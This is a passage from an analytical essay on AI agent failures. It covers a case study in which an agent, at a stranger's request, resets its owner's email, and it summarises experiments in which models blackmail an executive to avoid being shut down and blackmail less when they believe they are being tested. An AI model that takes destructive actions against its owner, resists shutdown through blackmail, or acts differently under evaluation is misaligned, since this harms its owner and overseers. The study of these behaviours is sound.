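In the first case study, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. The reset cut Ash off from its email, and Ash never properly checked that the secret was gone.

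Ash paused before taking a drastic step, but it asked Natalie, who wanted the step taken, instead of Chris, the owner it would harm. An agent that maximised expected utility on Chris's behalf would have given little weight to a stranger's secret and a lot to Chris's email. Natalie succeeded by appealing to norms of helpfulness and confidentiality, which Ash applied without considering whose interests came first.

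Other failures involved neither kind of norm. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. This was an ordinary error, but an adversary could use a similar loop to run up a company's bills.

The agents also resisted some attacks. For example, they refused to help forge emails and rejected an attempt at social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up access or information. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure how often attacks succeed, since one success is enough to prove a weakness exists. They also let untrusted people contact the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Many of these breaches might therefore be rarer in a more careful deployment.

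The case studies suggest that an agent needs a reliable way to verify who is speaking, and limits on what anyone other than its owner can ask it to do. The repairs that decision theorists propose, such as capping an agent's utility or making it updateless, would not help it determine whether a message came from its owner.

### AI models that make threats

An AI agent can also make threats itself. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model managed email for a fictional company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

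The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and showed it a secret it could use for blackmail. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. These rates therefore don't show how often a deployed model would do the same.

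In 2026 Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and said the models' later training had failed to correct the behaviour. If this is right, a model may make a threat partly because the situation resembles a familiar story, rather than because it has calculated that the threat would help it achieve its goal.

That would make some defences less reliable. Refusing to pay would do little to deter a model that, much like Parfit's forgetful bomber, threatens people whether or not it expects them to give in. A surrogate goal might not help either, because it works only if the threatener notices the decoy and chooses to target it.

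The blackmail experiments show that a model can recognise damaging information and use it as leverage without being told to. They don't show how models would treat other AI agents, because the victim was a fictional person. In theory, CDT and EDT agents are attractive targets because a blackmailer can respond to their decision rule, but the experiments didn't test whether the model would do this. The experiments on extorting learning agents come closer, but those agents were small networks that the researchers had trained to raise their own scores.

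A direct test would let a model earn money honestly or by threatening several AI agents, some known to pay and others known to refuse. If the model threatened mostly the agents that pay, it would be exploiting their decision rule. If it threatened both kinds equally often, a reputation for refusing would offer little protection against it.
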